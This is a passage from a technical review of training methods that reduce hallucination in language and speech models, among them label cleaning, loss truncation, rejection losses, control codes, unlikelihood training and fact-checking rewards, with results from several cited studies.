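The improvement carried over to two other dialogue datasets. The model trained on the corrected labels hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies on TopicalChat, compared with 71.4% for a T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the corresponding rates were 48.4% and 68.4%. However, the model with corrected labels was slightly less cooperative on both datasets, and less engaging on TopicalChat.

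Human judges were important here because the automatic detector probably missed many errors written in the style of the corrected replies. Dziri and colleagues had trained both the detector and the second model on those corrections, and the detector found hallucinations in just 4.3% of the model's replies.

The researchers also tested replies to 200 questions that the text could not answer. A model trained on the corrected data responded appropriately to 83.2% of them, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original data. But the two models also used different training methods, so the new labels may not explain the whole gap.

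### Cleaning preference data

With preference data, a developer can drop a comparison or reverse it, so that the losing answer becomes the preferred one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did both with 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets. People labelled a small part under strict rules. Language models then labelled more, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide, and reward models helped to sort the rest. About 26 million pairs remained. Adding the other 14 million with their preferences reversed raised the best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels must therefore have been wrong in a consistent way.

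The rules for human annotators required them to use a search engine whenever a choice depended on facts. To test how much the rules mattered, the researchers had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs and trained a reward model on each. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the average score by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, the gain was 1.1 points. With the full rules, including search engines and help from language models, it was 3.2 points.

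This fits the earlier calculation, in which an invented founding year loses its advantage once enough raters check it. But the full rules added several kinds of help at once, so searching for facts may explain only part of the gain. Cleaning by language models without human examples added 0.1 points, and 12 million uncleaned pairs added almost nothing.

The resulting reward models are better at recognising true answers. On the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a standard test, the main eight-billion-parameter model scored 84.6, compared with 69.9 for the company's earlier model of the same size. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the amount and variety of the data, rather than to fact-checking in particular.

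It is less clear whether chatbots trained with these reward models make fewer false statements. The researchers trained versions of Llama and Qwen with them and reported higher scores on ArenaHard, MT-Bench and WildBench, which test general answer quality and don't count false claims. A reward model that recognises more true answers should help, but a chatbot might still learn to add unsupported details that the reward model scores too highly.

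### What filtering removes

Dropping faulty examples can also remove the situations where a model most needs training. This is a particular risk in speech recognition, where many developers train new models on transcripts generated by Whisper.

*Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia and its partners used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe about a million hours of speech in 25 European languages and then filtered the results. They first ran a voice detector to keep silent audio from reaching Whisper. After transcription, they dropped any recording whose transcript contained repeated phrases, implausibly long words or one of Whisper's stock phrases, such as a French subtitle credit to Radio-Canada. They also dropped transcripts with far too many or too few characters for the length of the audio. About 61% of the hours remained.

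The filtering worked well for ordinary transcription. An English recogniser trained on 14,000 hours of Granary's data had an average word error rate of 12.57% on a set of public benchmarks. The same design trained on 23,500 hours from an earlier, less strictly filtered collection had a rate of 12.68%.

Zolkepli objects that this kind of filter removes the evidence of a fault without fixing it. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over closing music, the filter detects the phrase and drops the recording. A student, meaning a model trained on Whisper's transcripts, then never learns to output nothing for such music.

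Even before any filtering, speech datasets contain little of this kind of audio, because their makers cut recordings to the parts where someone speaks. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which Whisper either produced repetitive loops or transcribed words where a voice detector found no speech. These were 54.7% of the clips in AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips not cut this way, but only 0.41% of those in GigaSpeech, which has podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the speech.

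The claim about students rests on how developers build their datasets. Zolkepli did not test any students, and there are reasons to doubt that the claim holds for all of them. Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025), in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, recovered 36,000 hours of non-speech audio that Granary's filters had removed and paired it with empty transcripts to train Canary, a recogniser built on Granary data. This audio made up about 2% of Canary's training data and was meant to counter behaviour the model might inherit from Whisper. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, note that the developers of Distil-Whisper, another student, found it less prone to hallucination than Whisper on long recordings.

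Still, the empty labels did not make Canary silent. NVIDIA reports on its *Canary 1B v2* page that the model wrote an average of 134.7 characters per minute on 48 hours of audio used to test for invented text. There is no figure for the same model trained without the non-speech audio, so we cannot tell how much the 36,000 hours helped.

### Silence alone, or silence and speech

A recogniser can avoid inventing text by outputting very little, so Zolkepli tested models on speech as well as on silence and noise. The speech included thousands of clips in which a synthetic voice says one of Whisper's stock phrases and the correct output is that phrase.

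Zolkepli first compared five existing models. Three were from OpenAI, and two were versions that the Malaysian company Mesolitica had trained further on Malay speech and non-speech audio.

| Model | Words on silence | Words on other non-speech sounds | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 89.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
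| Whisper turbo | 59.5% | 80.7% | 68.0% | 3.5% |
| Malaysian v2 | 35.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% | 3.5% |
| Malaysian turbo v3 | 16.7% | 9.3% | 41.1% | 10.6% |

The two Malaysian models invented less text but missed more real speech. Malaysian turbo v3 wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. Both also did badly in most other languages, but that may come from their focus on Malay rather than from the non-speech audio. The five models differ in too many ways to tell which is the cause.

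(The rates also depend on what counts as output. All three OpenAI models wrote something for every clip of silence, if only a full stop.)

Zolkepli therefore ran a controlled experiment with Whisper large-v3, using 33 training set-ups that differed in how many of the model's weights could change, where those weights were and how fast they changed. Zolkepli ran each set-up twice. One run used non-speech audio with empty labels, plus some Malay speech and some clips of repeated words. The other used the same material plus 22,845 synthetic recordings of stock phrases with correct transcripts.

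The phrases used to label the new examples came from four public lists. One was Barański and colleagues' collection of phrases that Whisper produced on speechless audio, and another was Granary's list of phrases for identifying transcripts to delete.

Training without the spoken phrases mostly did more harm than good. In the 30 runs that kept the word error rate on English audiobooks at 4% or below, the model wrote words on between 80% and 98% of real voice-free recordings, down from 99.9%, but it recovered only between 53% and 61% of the spoken phrases, down from 69.8%. Two other runs wrote words on only 15.0% and 7.1% of the voice-free recordings. The run with the lower figure recovered 29.2% of the spoken phrases, and its English word error rate more than tripled.

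Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words in 31 of the 33 pairs, and the two exceptions were these very quiet runs. In 32 pairs, it also raised the share of phrases recovered. Invented words fell by a median of about 12 percentage points, and the share of phrases recovered rose by a median of about 19.

The fall in invented words is the more surprising result. Every run used 16,000 clips, of which 77% had an empty label in the runs without the stock phrases and 47% in the runs with them. The models trained with the phrases therefore had roughly 40% fewer examples of silence, yet they became better at outputting nothing when there was no speech. Zolkepli's explanation is that a model trained mainly on empty labels learns to write less in general, whereas one also trained on clips of the stock phrases has to learn what distinguishes speech from noise.

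A developer who chose models by log loss would have picked the wrong ones. In the main group of runs, training without the phrases nearly always ended with a lower loss, because an empty transcript is easy to predict, but the models with the lower loss recovered fewer phrases.

Zolkepli's preferred run improved on the original Whisper in three respects and got worse in two:

| Measure | Whisper large-v3 | After training |
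|---|---|---|
| Words on silence | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Words on real voice-free audio | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

The last row shows the main drawback. All 66 trained models did worse than the original across the 58 languages, and the best had a character error rate of 38.1%. Testing only in English would have revealed almost none of this damage. The spoken phrases reduced it in most pairs but didn't prevent it. The only ordinary speech in the training data was Malay, so adding speech in more languages might help.

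The preferred run also slightly exceeds the 4% limit Zolkepli set for English word errors. Among the runs within that limit, the one that invented text least often wrote words on 61.1% of the voice-free recordings and recovered 81.0% of the phrases, with English accuracy unchanged. This is still a clear improvement, though smaller than the preferred run's.

Some of the measurements are less reliable than they look. The silence test has only 42 clips, so the fall from 61.9% to 2.4% means a drop from 26 clips to one. The voice-free recordings were chosen because a Whisper model had produced words for them, so the starting figure of 99.9% was almost guaranteed. That selection exaggerates the improvement over the original model, though it should matter less when comparing two trained models.

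The phrase test has a similar weakness because its voices are synthetic, like those in the training data. Part of the rise from 69.8% to 82.7% could reflect practice with synthetic speech. The paired runs also can't show that the stock phrases themselves mattered, because adding them also added more speech and more languages and reduced the share of silence. A third set of runs with the same number of ordinary synthetic sentences would separate these explanations. All the runs started from Whisper large-v3, so the results may not apply to other models.

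### Training only part of the model

*Calm-Whisper* used only non-speech audio and barely affected accuracy, which seems at first to contradict Zolkepli. Each layer of Whisper's decoder has 20 attention heads, which determine how much each piece of text already written influences the next. Wang and colleagues switched these heads off one at a time, across all layers, while Whisper large-v3 processed the city noises in UrbanSound8K. With all heads on, the model produced text for 99.97% of the clips. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together cut that to 24.1%, but raised the word error rate on clear English speech from 2.12% to 3.57%.

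They then switched the three heads back on and trained only those, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty labels. After five passes through the data, Whisper produced text for 15.51% of the noise clips, and its word error rate on speech was 2.19%. When they trained the whole decoder on the same data for three passes, it produced text for almost none of the noise clips, but its word error rate on speech was 100%.

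Limiting the training to three heads evidently preserved most of Whisper's accuracy in English. But Wang and colleagues didn't test stock phrases or other languages, and many of Zolkepli's runs without spoken phrases got worse at both while staying accurate on English audiobooks. Zolkepli also found that runs which could change only the attention layers stayed much noisier than those which could change other layers too. That comparison used a different training method and different recordings, so it doesn't show that Calm-Whisper's approach would fail. Testing Calm-Whisper on Zolkepli's spoken phrases and 58 languages would show whether training three heads can make Whisper ignore noise without also making it ignore speech.

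## Changing the loss, and how it compares with cleaning

To clean labels, a developer first has to find the unsupported content. Loss truncation avoids this step by treating high loss as a sign that a label may contain such content. The labels stay as they are, but training ignores those with the highest loss, which are the hardest for the model to predict. Kang and Hashimoto proposed the method after checking how well loss identifies unsupported content in Gigaword, the collection of news headlines.

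They classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% needed facts missing from the input sentence. For example, the headline "Milk on Her Lip Shalala Raises Eyebrows" goes with a sentence saying only that Donna Shalala is sporting a mustache to promote public health. An ordinary model's loss averaged 34.3 on the headlines that needed new facts and 20.5 on the rest. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% needed new facts. (A headline's loss is the total over its words, so some of this gap may come from length.)

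### A loss with an upper limit

Log loss has no ceiling, so a single dated training summary is enough to give an infinite loss to a summariser that never writes dates. Total variation distance measures the gap between the labels' distribution p and the model's distribution q differently:

TV(p, q) = ½ × [sum over y of |p(y|x) − q(y|x)|]

Total variation distance is always between 0 and 1. If only five of every 100 medical summaries end with a search date, a model that never gives a date but otherwise matches the labels has a total variation distance of 0.05 from them. A few bad labels can therefore change the result only a little, however low a probability the model gives them.

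The distance also measures how easily someone could tell the model's outputs from the labels. Suppose a judge sees one text at a time, half of them labels and half outputs, and must say which each one is. If the best possible judge is wrong in a share e of cases, the distance is 1 − 2e, as Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) prove in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. In the example, a date shows that a human wrote the summary, but the judge can only guess about the other summaries and is wrong 47.5% of the time overall.

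Total variation tolerates a model that ignores bad labels, but it doesn't favour one. A model that copies the labels' proportions exactly, including the false dates, has a distance of zero. Its advantage over log loss appears when a model is too limited to match all its labels and has to leave some unmatched.

It is also hard to train on directly. Kang and Hashimoto tried training a model against a judge of this kind, but this did much worse than ordinary training. (*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* later tried, in 2023, to minimise the distance itself, or at least an upper bound on it.) Kang and Hashimoto therefore looked for a way to keep log loss and still limit the distance.

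### Loss truncation step by step

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds the square of the total variation distance by half the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the part of log loss that depends on the model. But the divergence is infinite for the summariser that never gives a date, so the inequality puts no limit on the distance in that case.

Kang and Hashimoto's solution is to leave out a share c of the labels. If p_t is the distribution of the labels that remain, they prove that

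TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ × KL(p_t, q) + 2c + c²

The proof uses the fact that removing a share c of the labels shifts their distribution by at most c. If a is the distance from q to p_t, then the distance from q to p is at most a + c, and its square is at most a² + 2ac + c². Pinsker's inequality limits a², and 2ac is at most 2c because a cannot exceed 1.

In the example with five dated summaries, leaving them out gives a limit of 0.32 on the distance. The true distance is 0.05, so the limit is loose but finite. Once c passes about 0.41, the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, and so rules nothing out. Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6 on Gigaword, so the theorem guarantees nothing there, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiment.

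The theorem also doesn't say which labels to leave out. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they leave out the ones with the highest loss:

1. Train the model on everything with ordinary log loss. Early losses reveal little about the labels, and a headline with an invented fact can still teach the model to write fluently.
2. Record the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and use them to set a cutoff that a share c of examples exceeds. Update the cutoff every 10,000 examples.
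3. Continue training, but count the loss as zero for any example above the cutoff.

Unlike total variation, this can train even a perfectly flexible model to stop adding dates. If the cutoff excludes every dated summary, the model gets its lowest loss by never including a date.

### The human ratings

For 312 articles, crowdworkers rated how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article. The truncated model's headlines averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the journalists' own and 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search. A model could outscore the journalists because about a third of their headlines contain facts that the article text lacks.

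The score of 3.79 also depended on a second technique, rejection sampling. The system wrote many headlines for each article and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Kang and Hashimoto did not collect these ratings for truncation alone, or for an ordinary model with rejection sampling. The decoding method clearly had a large effect. The ordinary model scored 2.96 with plain sampling and 0.55 points more with beam search, a gain about twice the remaining gap to the truncated model.

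Some evidence supports truncation by itself. With plain sampling, it raised a quality score based on human judgements from 0.58 to 0.70, while a score for variety fell from 0.98 to 0.88. But the judges rated how typical a headline seemed, not whether the article supported it. For an article about floods in southern Africa, the ordinary model wrote a headline that mentioned an earthquake. The model trained with truncation wrote about the floods, although one of its headlines said that thousands had been "evacuated" where the article said they were homeless.

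### Ignoring single words

An invented fact is often only a word or two in an otherwise accurate label. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tracked summarisers as they trained on XSum. The models gave unsupported words in the labels lower probabilities than supported ones, and learned them later. Errors in the summaries gradually increased during training. The ROUGE-1 score of BART, a widely used model from Facebook, also rose, from 41.9 a tenth of the way through to 44.7 at the end, so a developer relying on ROUGE would have kept training despite the growing errors.

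The researchers then trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, and for another 5,000 steps they ignored the half of the words with the highest loss. According to an automatic detector, this made the model's summaries more faithful than ordinary training did. Skipping the half of the training summaries with the highest loss didn't improve on ordinary training. The researchers suggest this is because three or four wrong words hardly affect the average loss over a 20-word summary.

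In one label in their data, Jack Lam has signed a two-year contract until 2018. Training correctly skipped "Jack" and "2018", which the article never mentions. It also skipped "two" but kept "year", which is easy to predict after "two".

This is a serious weakness when the unsupported content is a whole phrase. If 80 of 100 medical summaries give a search date, the model's loss is only 0.22 at the start of the phrase, almost zero on the rest of the fixed wording, and about 3.2 on the month. Word-level truncation would remove the month but keep "The evidence is current to", which the model would still have to complete. Skipping the whole summary would remove the opening too. Word-level truncation suits cases like "Jack Lam" better, because the sentence works without the extra word.

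A developer can also use a detector, instead of the loss, to choose which words to ignore in training. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, did this for XSum's training labels, and human raters found the resulting summaries more factual than those from ordinary training or loss truncation. Ignoring unsupported entities helped much less on Adams and colleagues' hospital records.

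Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, applied the idea to labels written by another model. They trained a Chinese-English translator on only 870 pairs of patent sentences, had it translate 2.9 million more Chinese patent sentences, and trained a new model on the results. To create artificial errors for training their detector, they removed words from correct sentences, let BART fill the gaps without seeing the source, and marked the words that changed.

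The detector classified 10.0% of the words in the new model's translations as hallucinated after ordinary training. Skipping the translations with the highest loss lowered this to 8.3%, and ignoring the marked words lowered it to 6.4%. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the last method, because the same detector chose the words to ignore and scored the results. But BLEU, which doesn't use the detector, also improved, from 19.3 to 20.3.

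Zhou and colleagues also tried deleting the marked words from the labels. This worked less well than ignoring them in the loss, probably because it left many ungrammatical sentences. Ignoring a word avoids that problem because the word stays in place as context for the ones that follow. Neither method can fix a label that is wrong throughout. Results collapsed as the researchers added more very noisy Nepali-English web data, possibly because many of the sentence pairs were in the wrong languages.

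### Letting the model reject a word

Ignoring a word tells the model nothing about what to write instead. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, therefore give the model an extra option at each step, which is to reject whatever word the label has there. Let r be the probability of rejecting, and let s be the probability that the model gives the label's word if it doesn't reject. The loss for that word is

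loss = −(1 − r) × log s − α × log(1 − r)

Rejecting shrinks the first term, which is the ordinary log loss. The second term is a penalty that stops the model from rejecting everything.

For the search date, the average log loss on the month is about 3.2. With α set to 1, as in most of the experiments, the total is lowest when r is 1 − 1/3.2, or 0.69. In general, the model rejects only where its average log loss is above α. It learns to recognise those places from the input and the words so far, so it can also do this in a new article.

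The formula measures uncertainty, which is not quite the same as lack of support. If three words would fit a sentence equally well, the average log loss is 1.1, and the new loss slightly favors rejecting all three even if the article supports them. This may be why Cao and colleagues used the new loss only for entities, such as names and amounts.

The finished summariser never outputs a rejection. Instead, beam search lowers the score of any candidate summary that contains words the model would otherwise reject. In one example, according to the BBC's label, a cancer research centre in Manchester received £12.8m, a figure missing from the article. Ordinary BART's six best candidates contained six different amounts, from £1.2m to £5m. The new system wrote that details of the centre "have been revealed".

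The table compares the methods on 3,000 XSum articles. One automatic detector classified each summary as faithful or unfaithful, and another estimated the share of entities that were unsupported and false.

| Training | Faithful summaries | False entities | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.6% | 17.2% | 45.1 |
| Truncation, 70% of summaries | 38.8% | 15.9% | 42.7 |
| Truncation, 70% of words | 41.7% | 19.9% | 35.5 |
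| Rejection loss | 39.1% | 13.5% | 45.1 |
| Rejection loss and penalty in beam search | 43.4% | 10.8% | 41.4 |

Word-level truncation made more summaries faithful but also raised the share of false entities, which fits the worry about phrases that lead up to a missing fact. The rejection loss improved both measures without lowering ROUGE, but it needs beam search. With greedy decoding, the system made almost as many errors as ordinary BART. By the time it reaches the amount, it has already written that the university "has been awarded" something, and it has no other candidate to switch to.

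In a comparison on 150 articles, people also judged the new system's summary more faithful than ordinary BART's 39% of the time and less faithful 23% of the time. Against word-level truncation, the figures were 32% and 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Cao and colleagues tested the rejections directly on 835 entities that people had already checked. The model rejected 78% of the false ones, 13% of those the article supported, and 25% of those that were true but not in the article. Doubling α cut the rejection of true entities by more than half, but also lowered the rejection of false ones to 69%.

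### Softer labels

*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that models become overconfident because of a different feature of the ordinary loss, which treats one next word as right and every other word as wrong in each example. Its method adds a second term that rewards a small model for matching a larger model's probabilities, which are usually spread over several words.

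The gains were small. On XSum articles, an automatic measure of consistency with the source rose from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama 2 7B, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the gains were 1.4 points or less. For Llama 2, a second measure of hallucination got slightly worse on both sets of articles.

The argument is also incomplete, because a model trained with log loss on single words can still learn to spread its probability over several words when the labels differ between examples. The medical summariser gave each of the 24 months the same probability, even though every label named only one. Soft labels from a larger model that also lacked the date would contain the same 24 probabilities. They could still help a model that has too few examples to learn the true proportions, or one that benefits from the larger model's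 better understanding of the text.

### Marking the labels instead of skipping them

Control codes keep all of the training signal, whereas every form of truncation discards some of it. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, estimates how much unsupported content each label has and puts a code for that amount in front of the input. The model learns from both clean and noisy labels but associates them with different codes. In use, the developer always supplies the code for the least unsupported content. In the medical example, the 20 undated summaries would get one code and the 80 dated ones another, so none of the examples with the first code would teach the model to add a date.

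Filippova tested this on WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia fact boxes and first sentences. She notes that the amount of noise is much harder to estimate than, for example, length. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) argues that one code for a whole label is too coarse, because labels depart from their inputs at particular words, so it scores each word separately.

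The CTRL chatbot's control tokens worked the same way, and the chatbot often avoided unsupported replies by copying the source text. A control token can only select among the kinds of writing in the training data. If the most faithful labels are also the ones closest to the source, the model will learn to copy.

Another option is to train against the errors. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* uses summaries written by four small language models. GPT-4o marked the unfaithful passages in about 112,000 of them. The baseline model was trained only on summaries with no marked passages, so it already benefited from dropping bad examples. The researchers tested three ways to use the marked summaries.

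Two of them change the loss on the marked words. If q is the probability that the model gives a marked word and ε is a weight, the losses are

gradient ascent: ε × log q

unlikelihood training: −ε × log(1 − q)

Both push q down, but they differ as q approaches zero. The gradient ascent loss keeps falling without limit, so training can always lower it by making an already improbable word even less probable. The unlikelihood loss levels off at zero. This difference probably explains why gradient ascent helped only with a tiny weight, 0.01, and eventually destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text when the researchers raised it. Unlikelihood training still improved faithfulness with a weight of 0.7. An unbounded loss is therefore a problem here too, although its sign is reversed.

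The third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on the faithful summaries and another on the unfaithful ones. It then adds a portion of the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts a portion of the second's.

GPT-4o rated the consistency of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of chat conversations at 4.58 out of 5 for the baseline, 4.64 for gradient ascent, 4.75 for unlikelihood training and 4.76 for task vector negation. For the smallest model, with one billion parameters, unlikelihood training raised the score from 4.04 to 4.17, while task vector negation lowered it slightly. GPT-4o had also marked the training data, so its ratings might favour models trained on its own judgements. Results from AlignScore, a separate detector, mostly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings. A third measure, BARTScore, often moved in the opposite direction, but the researchers set it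 aside because it rewards high word probabilities, which these methods deliberately reduce.

In one example conversation, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons, and he tells her to text him the address of the shop. The baseline wrote that Robert helped by providing the address. After unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that he asked for it.

### Truncation against cleaning

Flores and Cohan compared truncation directly with cleaning on five datasets. Cochrane pairs the abstracts of medical reviews with plain-language summaries, and it is the source of the search dates. MedEasi and ASSET pair sentences with simpler versions. The other two are XSum and the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The researchers fine-tuned BART on each dataset in five ways:

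- ordinary training;
- loss truncation, based on the loss of the whole label;
- entity truncation, which also skips whole labels but ranks them by the loss on names, dates and numbers alone;
- dropping each sentence of a label that contains an entity missing from the source;
- dropping every example whose label contains such an entity.

They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained an entity not in the source. The first row of the table gives the results of the same test on 100 labels from each dataset.

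| | Cochrane | MedEasi | ASSET | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68% | 80% | 14% | 74% | 83% |
| Ordinary training | 69.3% | 35.7% | 17.0% | 68.1% | 76.9% |
| Loss truncation | 42.7% | 4.6% | 14.2% | 58.8% | 72.6% |
| Entity truncation | 20.6% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| Dropping sentences | 42.1% | 7.0% | 12.8% | 32.0% | 70.0% |
| Dropping examples | 37.1% | 9.7% | 22.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

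Some form of truncation did best on the three smaller datasets, and some form of cleaning did best on the two large news datasets. Flores and Cohan suggest that noisier datasets need the more aggressive treatment. This explanation fits the news datasets but not MedEasi, which had the second-noisiest labels and the best result for truncation.

After one pass through Cochrane, the average loss was 1.59 on unsupported entities and 0.33 on supported entities in the same labels. Search dates are nearly impossible to predict, so their loss is high, and ranking labels by their entities finds them. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the averages were closer, at 1.84 for unsupported entities and 1.45 for supported ones. On XSum the order was reversed, with unsupported entities at 0.95 and supported ones at 1.35, so a method that skips high losses would tend to keep the unsupported names there and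 lose the supported ones.

A model may predict a name that is missing from the article more easily than one that appears in it, because some missing names are easy to guess. One XSum article describes two buses on fire outside a hotel, and the label adds that this happened in Belfast. A model trained on many BBC stories may assign "Belfast" a fairly high probability in such a report. The choice of model probably matters too. Flores and Cohan started with a version of BART already trained on XSum, including these labels. Goyal and colleagues, who found that unsupported words had lower probabilities, started with a BART that had not been trained on XSum. If models learn unsupported words late, truncation has to start before they have learned them.

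Whole-label losses separated good labels from bad even less well. On XSum, they averaged 0.049 for labels with unsupported entities and 0.043 for the others. Most words in a label are not entities, so the losses on entities have little effect on the whole-label loss.

### Why the winner changes

How well each cleaning method works depends on how many sentences the labels have. CNN and Daily Mail summaries have several, so deleting one usually leaves a usable label. Deleting sentences kept nearly all of the 287,113 training examples and cut hallucination by more than half. Dropping whole examples left 187,465 and barely reduced it. XSum's labels are single sentences, so the two methods do almost the same thing, leaving 110,754 and 110,745 examples. Their results, 70.0% and 69.3%, therefore show roughly how much two similar runs can differ.

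Cleaning might have done better on XSum with a better filter. Cleaning removed about 46% of the training examples, but 83 of the 100 test labels that the researchers checked had an unsupported entity. Unless the training labels are much cleaner than the test labels, the filter must have missed many labels with unsupported entities.

On Cochrane, dropping examples removed too much data, leaving only 245 of 3,568 training examples. In one test case, the resulting model and both truncated models avoided inventing a search date. The model trained after dropping sentences gave two dates, presumably because the filter had missed some of the sentences that contain such dates.

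The best result on Cochrane, 20.6% for entity truncation, needs some caution too. The method adds up the losses of all the entities in a label, so a label with no entities scores zero and is always kept, while one with many is likely to be dropped. This steers the model towards summaries that name very little, and the hallucination measure counts only names. The summaries also became less like the references. ROUGE fell from 44.7 with ordinary training to 37.6 with loss truncation, 33.7 after dropping sentences, 31.9 after dropping examples and 21.8 with entity truncation.

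Some drop in ROUGE is welcome when the references contain unsupported dates, but one missing sentence can't explain a loss of more than half. QuestEval, an automatic measure that uses questions to compare texts, also fell, from 0.546 to 0.446. In the test case, entity truncation produced a summary with no false date but a garbled medical term, "transabdominal amniotics". On the news datasets, ROUGE hardly fell, and dropping sentences raised it from 29.9 to 34.5 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

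All these figures come from single training runs. The measure misses any error that uses only entities from the source, such as giving one trial's result to another. It also counts harmless inferences as hallucinations. The measure can support conclusions about large differences, like those on Cochrane, but not about how the methods rank on XSum.

### What high loss picks out

Truncation also drops examples, using the model's loss as the filter. It adds almost no computation and needs no detector. The selection changes as training continues, so a label skipped at one point can return later. The drawback is that loss measures how unexpected a label is to the model, so truncation can also drop labels that are unusual but correct.

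Suppose that one medical review in 100 finds that a treatment harmed patients, and that the model has not yet learned to identify those reviews. Its loss on the start of the warning is log 100, or 4.6, compared with 3.2 for an invented month, so truncation would remove the warning first. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their method, citing an article whose summary requires arithmetic, but they did not test how often their model rejects such labels.

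The opposite failure is also possible. If 80 of the 100 summaries ended with the same unsupported sentence, word for word, that sentence would have a loss of only 0.22. The 20 summaries that end without it would have a loss of 1.61 at that point. All else being equal, truncation would skip these faithful summaries, making the stock sentence even more probable and the faithful endings even less so. The method is therefore best at removing additions that are rare or varied, and a developer has to find stock phrases some other way.

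Better measures of surprise don't necessarily solve this. In a translation study, Meng and colleagues compared loss truncation with error norm truncation, which uses all the model's probabilities instead of only the one for the label's word. A word scores high if the model was confident in a different word, and lower if the model was merely unsure. With half of a German-English dataset mismatched, the BLEU score was 30.5 without treatment, 30.7 with loss truncation and 31.1 with the best version of error norm truncation. Two standard data-cleaning filters scored 30.0 and 30.4.

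But a model is unsure when it has to guess a month. With 24 equally likely months, the error norm is 0.98, which is below the researchers' cutoffs of 1.3 to 1.4. The method that did better on mismatched translations would therefore keep every search date.

Both approaches can lower scores when data are scarce. On a real web collection of 210,000 English-Sinhala sentence pairs, about 62% of them mismatched, ordinary training scored 7.0, the two filters scored 6.6 and 6.8, and truncation scored between 6.0 and 6.2. Meng and colleagues think that a model trained on so little good data never learns enough to identify wrong labels, and so discards useful ones. Their method, which keeps every label but gradually mixes in the model's predictions as the model becomes more confident, scored 7.8.

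## Rewarding checked facts and admitted ignorance

Training on a label raises the probability of text chosen in advance, so it makes an invented date less probable only indirectly. A reward scores what the model has already written, so it can penalise an invented date even if no training example contains it, and training then makes that date less probable.

RLHF already works this way, but its scores come from raters who often can't check what they read. Developers have tried replacing or supplementing those ratings with fact checks, or with a fixed score for admitting ignorance. Many use GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

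Suppose the medical summariser writes four summaries of a review, three with invented search dates and one with no date. If a checker gives −1 for an invented date and 0 for no date, the undated summary scores above the group's average of −0.75, so training favours it. If all four summaries had invented dates, they would all score −1, and training would not favour any of them.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

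Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used GRPO to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to write long factual answers. Their system scores each answer in four steps:

1. A larger Llama model lists the claims in the answer that someone could check.
2. A program searches Google for evidence on each claim.
3. The larger model decides whether the search results support the claim.
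4. A formula turns the total number of claims, T, and the number of supported claims, F, into a reward.

The formula is

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

An answer with 15 supported claims and five unsupported ones scores 15/21, or 0.71, on the first term. Leaving out the five unsupported claims raises that to 15/16, or 0.94, so the model can score higher without learning any new facts. But an answer with only three claims, all supported, scores 0.75, which is higher than the first answer's score. The second term therefore rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

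The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | – |
| Accuracy only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
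| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, with a large weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the best factual scores, but its answers were the least popular because the model padded them with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It called him an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

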